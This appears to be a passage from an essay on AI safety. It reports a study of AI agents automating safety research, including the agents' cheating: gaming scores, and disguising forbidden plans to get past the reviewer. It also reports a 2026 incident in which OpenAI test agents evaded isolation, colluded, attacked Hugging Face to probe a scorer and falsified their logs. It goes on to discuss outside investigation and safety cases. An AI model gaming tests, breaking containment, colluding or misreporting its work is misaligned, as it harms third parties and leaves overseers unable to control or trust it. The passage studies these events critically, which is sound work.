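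The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far the new method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. They took the geometric mean of these figures, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

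The agents made progress on all ten faults, and their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test for each fault that the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, they would win all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But progress could be partial. In two comparisons on agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, agents with the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

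Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

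According to the paper, this should not be read as a fair contest. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents could try something, see how it scored and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points either way, the highest score would be about eight points too high. A better comparison would let people run 150 experiments as well, though that would take them far longer than two days.

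In a second, more surprising comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to what was already in the literature. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human ideas, because in both groups they read the same earlier research, nearly all of which people had written.

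The part of the study closest to the old idea of an AI that improves AI involved two Anthropic models. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its normal safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model Sonnet 5 trained scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was working towards the same audit that produced the score, so some of the improvement may not extend beyond that audit.

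Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it built training data to resemble the tests, or described a forbidden plan in a way meant to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from a detected attempt. But the agents, the reviewer that approved their plans, and the program that confirmed cases of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If the model has a blind spot, all three may share it, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

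The study is evidence for learning about safety in stages. When people can define a fault, measure it and survive the failures, AI agents can search for remedies quickly and cheaply. The authors limit their claim to such faults. They hadn't tested whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks, and they note that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They also expect trouble with dangers that nobody has written a test for, with faults that are slow to study because they appear only after days of work, and with future agents that try harder to avoid detection.

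Those three exceptions cover much of what worried the proponents of Friendly AI. Automated researchers need a score to improve, and no early test reveals the fault in an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. The results also leave open whether an AI would preserve good goals when it changes itself, because here one system changed another, and people had decided beforehand which changes counted as improvements.

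### Developers as judges of their own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Over several days, some of them communicated, cooperated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI then let three outsiders spend six days at the company examining what had happened. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

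Their apparent motive was to score well, as with the boat in Coast Runners. A mistake in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They could already produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

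The agents also differed from the boat in ways that matter for the older arguments. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, an example in a working system of the gap between knowing and caring. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Many tried to alter the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Goertzel and Pitt had hoped that a community of AGIs would correct its members' mistakes, but these agents mostly helped one another cheat. The agents that joined were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have seen the messages.

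The outside investigators also faced limits. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any information that wasn't public, although METR says the report disclosed any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000. It had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and it says they are often unreliable. It also admits that when it chose some of its wording, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

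OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for METR's outside investigators. After they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. A company that investigates itself may also find such gaps, but nobody outside would know whether it had. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't try to verify it, so agreement between the two reports isn't a full independent check.

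According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR later said that a thorough investigation would need to establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Its own investigators had spent only six days at OpenAI, and the remedies were outside their scope.

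*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain, before anything goes wrong, why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety-critical industries already use such explanations, called safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI as still at an early stage. Some developers have promised something similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a commitment to prepare an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

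The July incident shows why it matters whether a safety case covers development as well as deployment. The agents did their damage during a test, so a safety case that covered only the released product would have missed it. One that covered the test would probably have relied on the claim that the agents were isolated. A reviewer could then have asked how OpenAI knew this, and checked by trying to pass a message from one agent to another.

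This works for claims that someone can test. A reviewer can check whether two programs can communicate, but nobody yet has a comparable check for whether a system's goals will stay the same after it redesigns itself. The most important claim in a clear and honest safety case for a self-modifying AGI might still be one that neither the developer nor the reviewer knows how to test. The July agents' behavior doesn't show whether such a test is possible. They were pursuing a passing score and didn't rewrite their own goals, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended.
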